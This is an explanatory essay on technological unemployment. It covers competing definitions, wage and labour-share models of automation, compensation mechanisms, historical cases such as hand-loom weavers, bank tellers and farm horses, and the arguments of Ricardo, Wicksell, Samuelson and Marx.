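# Technological Unemployment: When Machines Replace Labour, When They Raise Its Value, and Whether Long-Run Data Can Tell

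## What it means for a machine to replace a worker or to raise a worker's value

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by labour-saving technology. Economists have argued about it for about two centuries, though the phrase dates only from the late 1920s. Some think it is temporary because a growing economy finds new jobs for the people machines displace. Others are more pessimistic and think machines could permanently leave many people without work that an employer would pay for. A third group thinks the outcome depends on whether automation removes old work faster than new work appears, and that it could go either way. Nearly all of these economists accept that machines sometimes take people's work and sometimes make it more valuable, but they disagree about which effect prevails, for whom, and for how long.

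In early industrial Britain, machines first raised and then lowered the value of hand-loom weavers' work. Spinners twisted raw cotton into yarn, which weavers made into cloth on hand-operated looms. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Machines cut that to 2,000 hours after 1780 and to about 300 by the middle of the 1790s, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Some spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers. The years from about 1780 to 1800 became a golden age for hand-loom weavers, whose trade took in many former spinners. Then factories began to adopt the power loom, which did the weaver's own job. Between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of hand-loom weavers (their pay adjusted for changes in prices) fell by more than half, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to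 automation.

### Whose unemployment, and for how long

Whether the weavers' story is a case of technological unemployment depends on the definition, and Küsters and Schneider's *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025) shows how widely definitions differ. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies the term to particular types of worker whose skills machines have made redundant, and adds that overall unemployment need not rise. A much-cited 2002 article by Fabien Postel-Vinay uses it for the effect of technical change on the unemployment rate of the whole economy. If a weaver loses all work to the power loom while a new cotton mill nearby hires somebody else, the weaver is technologically unemployed by the dictionary's definition. Postel-Vinay's definition would not count this as technological unemployment, because the national rate has not changed.

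Writers also disagree about how long joblessness must last to count as technological unemployment. If the weaver finds work as a carter after six months, some will say that technology caused unemployment and others that the economy absorbs people quickly. This disagreement goes back to the origin of the term. Sumner Slichter, the American economist who probably coined it in 1928, wrote that the problem "will be with us permanently". Two years later John Maynard Keynes called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter extended the term to cotton pickers who lost their jobs because customers had switched to other fibres, and he also claimed that unemployment in ordinary recessions was technological.

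Economics journals often leave "technological unemployment" undefined. Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading journals, back to their first issues, for the phrase and found 133 relevant articles, 85 of which gave no definition. In 67 articles, the reader could not tell whether the author meant the whole economy, an industry or occupation, or individual people. Among the rest, 35 referred to the whole economy, 31 to a sector or occupation and 10 to individuals, with some articles in more than one category. Ninety-five articles did not indicate whether the unemployment was temporary or permanent. Of the others, 30 discussed only temporary unemployment, three only permanent unemployment, and five both.

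Yet 97 of the 133 articles state or imply that technological unemployment is possible in theory, and only four deny it. Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of this agreement is a misunderstanding, since people can accept the same phrase while meaning different things by it. Only 36 articles state or imply that technological unemployment has actually happened. The survey included only articles that use the exact phrase, so it is better evidence about how the term is used than about what economists in general believe.

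They address this by adding two adjectives to the term, whose core meaning is the loss of work to a new technology without immediate re-employment. One adjective gives the scale (aggregate, sectoral, occupational or individual), and the other says whether the condition lasts. "Impermanent occupational technological unemployment" describes weavers who spend some time without work and later find other jobs or give up looking. "Permanent aggregate technological unemployment" describes an economy in which the total demand for labour falls and nothing later makes up for it. They also follow the International Labour Organization's rule that an unemployed person must be looking for work. A society whose members work little because machines have made them rich therefore has no technological unemployment.

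That rule does not fit the weavers well. A weaver who keeps working for half the old pay is not unemployed, even though a machine has destroyed much of the value of the work. A fall in the demand for labour can mean fewer jobs or lower pay, but the simplest economic models allow only for lower pay, because they assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. In such models, whether a machine replaces workers or helps them depends on its effect on wages.

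### From output to wages

The models start from a *production function*, a rule that gives the output an economy gets from any combination of inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 chairs a day, and adding an eleventh without adding tools would raise output to 106. The six extra chairs are the *marginal product* of labour. If employers compete for workers, the wage settles at about the value of six chairs. An employer who paid less would lose staff to one who paid a little more, and an employer who paid more would lose money on the last person hired.

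The average product is higher, at ten chairs per worker, and the difference goes to whoever owns the tools. The ten workers receive six chairs each, or 60 of the 100, so the *labour share* of income is 0.6 and the capital share is 0.4.

Now suppose that a new machine raises output to 120 chairs with the same ten workers. Average output per worker rises from ten chairs to twelve, but the wage depends on what one more worker would add. If an eleventh worker would add five chairs, the wage falls by a sixth and the labour share drops from 60 to about 42 per cent. If the eleventh worker would add 6.6 chairs, the wage rises by a tenth, but the labour share still falls to 55 per cent because output has risen by a fifth. Workers can therefore become better off while their share of output shrinks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI and an ageing population, gives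 a recent example. For the values its calibration favours, more AI capital raises the wage and lowers the labour share, because output grows faster than pay.

The argument that wages follow marginal product depends on employers competing for workers and on workers being able to change jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that either condition held in the early factories. They think even technology that favoured labour would not have guaranteed higher pay, because few British workers could vote and the law barred them from bargaining collectively.

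### Two meanings of "complement"

Calling machines substitutes for workers or complements to them does not settle what happens to wages. Economists use "complement" in two senses, and capital can be a complement to labour in one sense and a substitute in the other.

Capital is a *q-complement* of labour if more capital raises labour's marginal product, and with it the wage. With only two inputs, this follows from *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. Under constant returns, adding one per cent to both inputs leaves the wage unchanged, because each worker has as much equipment as before. Adding one per cent more workers alone lowers the wage, because each worker then has less equipment. So adding one per cent more capital alone must raise the wage by the same amount. The argument does not depend on how easily machines can do people's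 work.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can swap one input for another. It is the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by one per cent relative to the cost of capital. If they use two per cent more machinery per worker, σ is 2. If they use only half a per cent more, because each machine needs its operator, σ is 0.5. Capital and labour are *gross substitutes* when σ is above 1 and *gross complements* when it is below 1.

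*Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that one per cent more capital raises the wage, in per cent, by the capital share divided by σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With a capital share of 0.4, the wage rises by 0.8 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by 0.2 per cent when σ is 2, so the gain is smaller when substitution is easier. Output rises by 0.4 per cent in both cases, so the labour share goes up when σ is 0.5 and down when σ is 2. Capital and labour can therefore be gross substitutes and q-complements at the same time, and calling them substitutes does not imply that machines will make anyone poorer.

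An economy can gain better technology as well as more capital. *Biased technical change* is progress that raises the productivity of one input relative to the other. *Capital-augmenting* progress lets each machine do the work of more machines, so it affects the wage in the same way as adding machines. *Labour-augmenting* progress lets each worker do the work of more workers, which usually, but not always, benefits workers.

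Suppose that better tools let every worker do one per cent more. Each now has one per cent more effective labour to sell. But effective labour has also become more plentiful relative to machines, so each unit of it fetches a lower price, and the price falls by the capital share divided by σ. The net effect of one per cent of labour-augmenting progress on the wage is therefore

1 − (capital share)/σ.

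With a capital share of 0.4 and σ at 0.5, the price of effective labour falls by 0.8 per cent and the wage rises by 0.2 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the price falls by 1.33 per cent and the wage falls by 0.33 per cent. Every worker is more productive, but the wage falls because workers are competing for too few machines. The wage rises only if σ is larger than the capital share. The table applies the formulas to four values of σ, with a capital share of 0.4 throughout. All figures, including those for the labour share, are percentage changes, not percentage points.

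| σ | Wage, after 1% more capital | Labour share, after 1% more capital | Wage, after 1% labour-augmenting progress | Labour share, after 1% labour-augmenting progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.33 | +0.93 | −0.33 | −0.93 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 1 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.20 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo put most estimates of σ between 0.5 and 1 and the capital share between 0.3 and 0.4, which would make a falling wage unusual. The formulas also hold the stock of machines fixed. If investors can keep adding machines without driving up their cost, the bottleneck disappears, and average and marginal productivity rise together.

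Early growth theory relied on the Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes σ at 1. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that this choice ruled out by construction any technical change that benefits capital at labour's expense. To study that possibility, economists had to use functions in which σ can take other values, and a large literature has since tried to measure σ.

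### When the machine takes over the task

The power loom moved weaving from people to machines, and so changed the production function itself. Neither kind of progress in the table describes this very well. Labour-augmenting progress would mean hand-loom weavers who weave faster, and capital-augmenting progress would mean better versions of the equipment they already used.

Acemoglu and Restrepo build their model around this difference. Output requires many *tasks*, units of work that either people or machines can do, and automation means that machines take over tasks that people used to perform. In the special case where σ equals 1, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people still do. If machines go from doing 40 per cent of the tasks to doing 50 per cent, the labour share drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Workers then get a smaller share of the new output than they got of the old, so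 their wage rises only if automation raises output by more than a fifth. In the general model, too, the labour share falls whatever the value of σ, and the wage can rise or fall.

Making a machine faster at a task it already does is capital-augmenting progress, which raises the demand for labour.

William Nordhaus has instead modelled automation as capital-augmenting progress, and James Bessen has modelled it as mainly labour-augmenting. In a model with two inputs and constant returns, treating automation as better capital rules out a fall in the wage before the economist looks at any data. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that this conflicts with evidence, including their own finding that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the American localities most exposed to them.

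### Many kinds of labour

The argument so far treats labour as a single input with a single wage, but the cotton trade employed different kinds of workers at different wages. The proof that more capital raises the wage also fails once there are three inputs. If the inputs are weavers, spinners and machines, adding one per cent more of all three leaves the weavers' wage unchanged, and adding only weavers lowers it, so adding spinners and machines together must raise it. But adding machines alone can lower the weavers' wage, provided that adding spinners alone would raise it by enough.

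Computers have since had similar effects on two groups of office workers. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine tasks that computers later took over, such as reconciling bank statements or computing prices. By 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

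Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, trace the difference to the tasks that computers left to workers. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerk's job, leaving problem-solving that fewer people could do. They took over the more skilled part of the inventory clerk's job, leaving counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can learn. As a result, pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. The pattern holds across 303 American occupations, but Autor and Thompson concede that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. An occupation's average pay can also rise partly because its less qualified workers have left, and the figures do not record what happened to them.

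So the computer replaced some accounting clerks and made others with the same job title more valuable. A group's share of employment can also shrink without machines replacing anyone in it. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), a review of 127 studies, gives the example of a technology that creates a new industry staffed mostly by skilled workers. Demand for less skilled workers falls relative to demand for skilled workers, even though no one has lost a job to a machine.

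## The view that displaced workers are reabsorbed

Optimists about technological unemployment accept that machines take jobs, but argue that the same machines create demand for labour elsewhere, which makes up for the loss in the long run. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist who had worked in the cotton industry, set out an early version of this argument in his *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803). As Küsters and Schneider relate, Say called the hardship of displaced workers a "transient evil" and gave several reasons to expect relief. Machines need people to build, install and maintain them, and cheaper goods leave everyone with more to spend. New machines also spread slowly, which gives governments time to hire displaced workers to build canals and roads. Say thought banning the machines would be useless because producers abroad would adopt them and win customers with lower prices.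 Workers at home would then lose their jobs anyway and gain no new ones.

Most economists of the next hundred years held a similar view, although David Ricardo abandoned it in 1821. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace the argument back to James Steuart, who wrote in 1767 that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly. In 1848 John Stuart Mill doubted that improvements in production often harmed the working classes as a whole, even temporarily.

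Mokyr and his co-authors conclude that large-scale technological unemployment did not occur during the Industrial Revolution. Early machines could do only a limited range of human work, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries that nobody had foreseen. The children of displaced weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators, but this example does not show what happened to the weavers themselves. The paper describes the transition as largely a matter of one generation, which could be the rest of a working life for a weaver of forty.

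Later optimists have applied the argument to computers and robots. David Autor argued in 2015 that commentators exaggerate the threat because they notice the tasks machines take over and overlook the tasks machines make more valuable. The Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov goes further, arguing in *The phantom of technological unemployment* that a long-run fall in the demand for labour is theoretically possible but has never happened.

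Kapeliushnikov accepts that temporary technological unemployment is real and always present to some degree. He cites Horst Feldmann's study of 21 developed countries from 1985 to 2009, which found that innovation raised unemployment for about three years, after which unemployment returned to its earlier level. He therefore uses the word "phantom" only for a lasting loss of jobs across the whole economy.

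### How an economy might replace the lost jobs

Karl Marx mockingly called the optimists' arguments "compensation theory", and economists still use the term *compensation mechanisms* for the ways labour-saving technology creates demand for labour. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions.

The first source of new jobs is making the machines. Suppose a machine lasts five years and replaces two workers who each earn £100 a year. It saves £1,000 in wages, so no employer will pay more than that for it. At the same wage, £1,000 buys at most ten years of work from machine-makers, the same amount the machine displaces. Materials, interest and the manufacturer's profit reduce that figure. Machine-making alone therefore cannot replace all the lost work unless output also grows or the machine-makers earn less than the displaced workers. If the machine is imported, the jobs making it are created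 abroad.

Kapeliushnikov considers lower prices the most fundamental channel. A firm whose production costs fall cuts its price to win customers, and as sales rise it needs more workers. This requires competition, because a firm without serious rivals can keep its old price and take the saving as profit. Customers must also buy a good deal more when the price falls.

If the firm keeps the saving, its owners may reinvest the profit, for example by building another factory, which creates work for builders first and factory staff afterwards. Ricardo himself described this mechanism. It fails if the owners leave the money idle because they expect weak sales, if they invest it in another country, or if they spend it on further machines that need few workers.

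Higher incomes can also create jobs in other trades. Shoppers who pay less for cloth have money left for shoes or theatre tickets, and workers whose new equipment makes them more productive may earn and spend more. This helps only if the people who gain spend the money on things that take labour to produce. Hötte and colleagues note that the gains may be unevenly shared and that income groups differ in how much of any extra income they spend.

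Gregory and co-authors, as reported by Kapeliushnikov, studied 238 regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010. They estimated that machines displaced 9.6 million jobs, while lower prices created 8.7 million and extra spending that spilled over into other regions created 12.4 million. The net gain was about 11.6 million jobs if the owners of capital spent all their additional income within Europe, but only about two million if they spent it all elsewhere.

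The last mechanism, which the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell identified, is a fall in wages. Displaced workers compete for jobs, which lowers pay and leads employers to hire more people and use fewer machines. How far pay must drop depends on σ. With a capital share of 0.4 and a fixed stock of machines, employing 10 per cent more workers lowers the wage by about 8 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by about 2 per cent if σ is 2. A minimum wage or a union agreement can block the fall. Lower pay also reduces workers' spending, which weakens the previous mechanism. Even when wages fall enough to reabsorb displaced workers, people who never lost their jobs earn less too.

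Studies disagree about which mechanism does most to reabsorb displaced workers. Among those Kapeliushnikov surveys, a 1981 study of the United States found that lower wages helped most and found no evidence that lower prices helped. A 1995 comparison of the United States and Italy found that lower prices had the strongest effect in both countries, yet technical change was associated with more jobs in the United States and fewer in Italy. A third study, of four countries, found that falling wages helped only in the more flexible American labour market.

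The evidence on the combined effect is more favourable to the optimists. Autor and Anna Salomons examined 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007, and Kapeliushnikov emphasises their findings. When output per worker rose by 10 per cent in one industry, employment there fell by about 2.5 per cent, but growth in other industries more than made up for it. Across the economy, a 10 per cent rise in output per worker went with about 2 per cent more employment. Hötte and colleagues likewise conclude from their review of 127 studies that new work typically more than offsets the work that technology displaces, although low-skilled and manufacturing workers have lost out.

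Their conclusion rests largely on counting the studies that support each effect, which gives little idea of the effects' size. Among studies that measure technology by productivity, the net effect on employment was more often negative than positive. Studies of single firms can miss job losses elsewhere, because innovative firms usually hire more people but may do so by taking customers from rivals that then cut jobs. Kapeliushnikov acknowledges this, and also that technology's effect on national employment is very hard to isolate because so many other things affect employment.

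### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Optimists often accuse their opponents of the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does leaves less for people. The term was originally a criticism of the idea that shorter working hours would reduce unemployment. In Kapeliushnikov's version, the mistake is to infer that a given percentage rise in output per worker must reduce the demand for labour by the same percentage. That would be true only if output stayed the same, and it rarely does, because cheaper production raises somebody's income. The share of American workers producing food fell from about 41 per cent in 1900 to about 2 per cent in 2000, and most of the labour that left moved into growing industries.

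Exposing the fallacy refutes one argument for technological unemployment, but it does not prove that such unemployment is impossible. Even if the amount of work can grow, machines may take over work faster than it grows. Kapeliushnikov agrees that theory cannot predict whether compensation will be partial, complete or more than complete. His confidence comes from the historical record, so it depends on the future resembling the past.

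The amount of work is not fixed, but that does not guarantee that the new work will pay a decent wage. The amount of work was not fixed for horses either, yet engines replaced most working horses while the economy kept growing. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, an essay on whether people could follow horses into decline, frames the question for workers as whether machines will reduce prices faster than they reduce wages. Even if everybody has a job, a worker whose wages fall by 10 per cent while prices fall by 20 per cent can buy 12.5 per cent more than before, but one whose wages fall by 30 per cent can buy 12.5 per cent less.

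### Why the same trade can gain jobs and later lose them

Within a single trade, whether displaced workers are reabsorbed depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Suppose a new loom lets each of 100 weavers make twice as much cloth. If wages do not change and competition forces employers to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. The *price elasticity of demand*, written ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

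If ε is 1.5, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^1.5, or 2.83. Each weaver now makes twice as much, so the trade needs 1.41 times as many weavers, or 141. If ε is 0.5, sales rise only 1.41 times and the trade needs 71 weavers. In general, doubling output per worker multiplies employment by

2^(ε − 1).

Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If ε is 0, customers buy no more cloth at the lower price and half the weavers lose their jobs, which is the lump-of-labour assumption applied to a single trade.

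Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses this relationship to explain why American industries gained jobs for decades while their productivity rose rapidly, and then lost them. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen's figures, as reported by Kapeliushnikov, show that cotton mills had about 20,000 production workers in 1820 and 450,000 at their peak around 1930, and have since fallen back to about 20,000. Steel employment rose from 10,000 workers in 1870 to 550,000 in 1960, then fell to 100,000.

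Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to many uses and value some far more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, a price cut therefore makes many new uses affordable. Once people can afford curtains as well as clothes, a further cut adds little to demand. The table gives Bessen's estimates of ε near the beginning and end of each industry's record, and the change in employment each implies when output per worker rises by one per cent.

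| Industry | Year | ε | Change in employment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | +1.13 |
| Cotton | 1995 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +2.49 |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +5.77 |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −0.85 |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The model tracks demand closely in all three industries, but each industry provides only one long rise and fall to test it on. Imports explain some of the later losses, in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. The model covers employment in only one industry at a time. When cloth gets cheaper and people stop buying more of it, they can spend the savings on something else, and former weavers may find work making it.

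The calculation also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them altogether. Bessen defends this assumption by noting that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operator had largely disappeared because of automation by 2010. But if a machine can do the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no extra demand for the worker. For that reason, and because markets may become saturated, Bessen applies the analysis to AI only for the next ten or twenty years.

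### Cash machines and bank tellers

Optimists often cite the cash machine, a comparison Bessen popularised. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Bessen's figures as reported by Econlife (2015). A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers and cost less to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time solving customers' problems. In a Fortune commentary (2026), the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard used the same example to make a point about AI, noting that the number of American tellers was "broadly stable" from 1980 through 2010.

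Cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches. The economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015), that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, so banks might have opened some of the new branches anyway. Much of the growth in teller jobs also came before the machines were common. According to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, which implies that the number rose by about 200,000 between 1970 and 1985 and by only 27,000 between 1985 and 2002.

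The number of tellers fell sharply after 2007. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, a survey of American employers, put it at 526,750. Later rounds of the survey show it rising to 607,960 in May 2007, then falling to 544,150 in May 2011, 423,570 in May 2020 and 340,820 in May 2023. The Bureau gives 339,200 for 2025, about 44 per cent below the 2007 figure, and projects 294,500 for 2035. The decline may have paused, since FRED's *Employed full time* series, which covers only full-time tellers, rose from a low of 163,000 in 2023 to 183,000 in 2025.

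The Bureau attributes the earlier growth to new branches and the decline mainly to online banking. Customers who can deposit a cheque with a phone have less reason to visit a branch, so banks need fewer branches. This differs from the saturation Bessen describes in cotton and steel. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but online banking then gave customers a substitute for the branch itself. Bessen's model leaves out such close substitutes, so a trade can lose its jobs sooner than the model predicts.

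An occupation can shrink without leaving its workers unemployed. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year until 2035, all to replace people who retire or change occupation, while the number of teller jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. On those numbers, banks could cut teller jobs by filling fewer vacancies, without dismissing anyone. But the counts don't show what happened to the tellers who left after 2007, some of whom may have moved to better jobs and others to worse ones or none.

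## The view that machines can make labour permanently redundant

The case that machines can do workers lasting harm goes back to a chapter that the English economist David Ricardo added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. Until then, Ricardo had agreed with the optimists that the capital which had employed displaced workers would employ them again in making something else. Acemoglu and Johnson think that automation in the textile trades probably changed his mind.

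Ricardo came to believe he had been wrong to assume that whatever raised the income of capitalists and landlords must also raise the country's total output. He now thought that a machine could make its owner richer while reducing total output, on which workers depended.

### Ricardo's arithmetic

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who both farms and manufactures necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000. The other £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities, which the capitalist sells to the workers over the year while paying them the same amount in wages. By the end of the year the workers have produced necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit, a return of 10 per cent on £20,000, and has £13,000 left to start the next year.

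One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. All the workers receive their usual wages, but the half still producing necessities make only £7,500 worth. The machine is also worth £7,500, so the capitalist is as rich as before. But after taking the usual £2,000 in profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 worth of necessities left to employ workers the next year.

| | Ordinary year (£) | Year the machine is built (£) | Years with the machine (£) |
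|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Necessities produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| New machine | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Profit consumed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Necessities left for next year's wages | 13,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

Ricardo called the £15,000 the *gross produce* and the £2,000 the *net produce*, the part left for profit and rent after wages. The machine halves the gross produce and leaves the net produce unchanged. The capitalist cares only about the net produce, so he has no reason to avoid the machine, even though more than half the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

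The loss of jobs follows from how Ricardo thought employers paid wages. In his account, workers live through the year on food that exists when the year begins, so the size of that stock limits how many people employers can hire. Later economists called the stock the *wage fund*. Frank Taussig's *Wages and Capital* traces the idea partly to the English countryside, where the typical labourer owned nothing and lived on what a farmer advanced. Building the machine takes half the workers away from replenishing the fund, so the fund shrinks and employers can hire fewer people. If the capitalist could import food, or borrow it against the machine's future output, the fund would not limit hiring in this way.

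In Ricardo's example, a smaller wage fund causes unemployment only if there is a floor under wages, because £5,500 could employ the whole workforce at 42 per cent of the old wage. Ricardo thought that in the long run wages stayed close to what workers needed to live on, so a smaller fund meant fewer workers at the same pay.

Ricardo expected the redundancy to be temporary. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and he thought these annual savings would soon restore the demand for labour and then raise it above its old level. He also admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and that in practice inventions come gradually and are mostly funded from new savings. His more lasting worry was that, as food became dearer and wages rose, employers would put a growing share of each addition to capital into machines. The demand for labour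 would then keep growing, but more slowly than capital. Like Say, he opposed discouraging machinery, but his reason was that capital would go abroad.

Ricardo's example also depends on special assumptions. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, rebuilt it with modern production theory and looked for assumptions that would yield exactly his figures. The figures hold, for instance, if the machine suits only one grade of land and the poorest land in use stays the same. Landlords then collect the machine's gains as higher rent, and the effect on employment depends on how they spend it. If they buy goods made by labour alone, the extra £8,250 of rent creates enough work to offset the £7,500 of lost employment. Ricardo similarly wrote that workers should want the rich to spend their money on servants rather than furniture.

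In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior objected that the facts were against Ricardo. He pointed out that the cotton cloth made each year for British buyers had risen from 227 million yards in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, after the power loom came into use. But hand-loom weavers' pay had collapsed, so the rise in output did not prove that workers had escaped harm.

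### Whether total output can fall

Knut Wicksell attacked Ricardo's logic at the turn of the twentieth century. He imagined ten equal estates, each employing 100 labourers at 500 shillings a year each and producing crops worth 100,000 shillings, so that each owner keeps 50,000 after wages. One owner then adopts a method that needs only 50 labourers and yields 77,500 shillings, which raises his profit to 52,500 despite the smaller harvest. If all ten owners did the same, total output would fall, as Ricardo had feared.

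Wicksell argued that the other estate owners would not all follow, because the dismissed labourers would compete for work and push wages down. If the wage drops to 450 shillings, each of the nine old-style estates finds it worthwhile to hire five more people, and the innovator takes back five, so all 1,000 labourers have work again. Total output is 1,001,500 shillings, a little more than the original million, and every estate makes the same profit of 55,150 shillings, so no other owner has a reason to switch. But the labourers' total earnings fall from 500,000 shillings to 450,000.

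Wicksell thus rejected Ricardo's claim about output but accepted his claim about workers. Under free competition, a labour-saving method raises total output partly by lowering wages. Since a wage floor would prevent this, Wicksell preferred to let wages fall, even below what a family could live on, and to make up the difference with poor relief.

The American economist Paul Samuelson later took Ricardo's side. His *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) showed that a profitable invention can reduce both wages and total output, and that Wicksell was wrong to think an efficient economy rules this out. Samuelson assumes, as Ricardo did, that population adjusts until wages equal subsistence. The machine in his argument is a robot that lasts for one period and does exactly the work of one man.

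Suppose 100 labourers produce 1,500 bushels of corn and each needs 10 bushels to live. Wages take 1,000 bushels and the landlord gets 500. Then someone invents a robot that costs 8 bushels to make. No employer will now pay a person more than about 8 bushels, which is not enough to live on, so the labouring population shrinks and robots replace it. The landlord spends 800 bushels a year on robots and keeps 700. Net produce has risen from 500 to 700, while gross produce, the total of everybody's income, has fallen from 1,500 to 700.

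Output is lower in this economy because there are fewer people to feed, even though nothing is wasted. Samuelson could therefore reject Wicksell's conclusion without finding an error in the arithmetic of the ten estates, where the number of labourers never changes. But the vindication does not concern unemployment, because Samuelson's labour market clears and the harm is a smaller population.

Two recent pieces reach similar results without relying on starvation. The forum post *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* replaces Ricardo's subsistence wage with either a legal minimum wage or the wage below which people prefer to live on savings or benefits. If automation pushes the market wage below that level, people stop working and output can fall. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) drops Wicksell's other condition, free competition.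 In its model, one firm is the only employer and the only seller, and better automation can lead it to produce less.

### Marx, and the problem of who buys the output

Karl Marx adopted Ricardo's claim that employers care about profit rather than employment. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he discusses Ricardo's example of an owner who makes £2,000 a year on £20,000 and would not mind whether the capital employed a hundred men or a thousand. In *Capital* (1867), Marx argued, without relying on the wage fund, that competition forces owners to reinvest their profits, and that a growing share of the investment goes into machines and materials rather than wages. Total employment can still rise, but mechanisation keeps putting people out of work, and they form an *industrial reserve army* of the unemployed. Employers hire from it in booms and add to it in slumps, and its competition for jobs holds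 down everyone else's pay.

In this account, individual unemployed workers may find new work, but the pool of unemployed people never empties. Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, reads Marx as making a stronger claim, that the gap between the growth of capital and the demand for labour widens as capitalism matures. Employment in industrial countries has risen over the long run since 1867 even as machinery has spread, which does not fit that claim well.

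A modern school of economists denies, for different reasons, that the economy automatically finds jobs for displaced workers. In *Technical Change, Effective Demand and Employment*, Cesaratto, Serrano and Stirati (2003) first challenge Wicksell's remedy of falling wages. They draw on a 1960s debate in which critics of standard theory showed that lower wages need not lead firms to use more labour. Machines are made with labour, and their cost changes with wages and interest rates. A fall in wages can therefore make a labour-saving method relatively cheaper, which may reduce firms' incentive to hire.

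Their second argument concerns *effective demand*, the spending that buyers actually do. Firms hire people to produce what they expect to sell. Cesaratto and his co-authors hold that investment in the long run follows expected sales, so it cannot lead a recovery. Growth then depends on spending that does not depend on current production, which they identify as exports, government purchases and part of consumption. Displaced workers find new jobs if that spending grows fast enough, but the market does not ensure that it will. Lasting technological unemployment is therefore possible, though a government could prevent it by spending more. Economists who think central banks can keep demand high enough by cutting interest rates see much less of a problem.

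Dismissed workers cut their spending. Skidelsky (2019) gives the Keynesian view that this loss of spending comes before the fall in prices and outweighs it, at least in the short run.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a reason why firms might knowingly bring this about. In its model, workers spend a larger share of their income on an industry's products than the owners of firms do, so replacing workers reduces the industry's sales. With ten equal firms, a firm that dismisses workers saves their wages but bears only about a tenth of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the owners as a group. The basic model has a single industry and fixed wages, so displaced workers cannot regain jobs by accepting lower pay, and their spending cannot create jobs for other displaced workers in another industry.

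### People and horses

Ricardo mentioned another case in which workers could lose even though total output rose. A farmer with 100 men might find that he could produce more by giving the food of 50 of them to horses. He would buy the horses, and the 50 men would have to find work in manufacturing or as servants.

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses had on farms, where tractors first reduced and then ended their role. American farms had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900, about 26 million at the peak in the late 1910s, and about 3 million by 1960. The number of tractors rose from about 250,000 in 1920 to 4.7 million in 1960.

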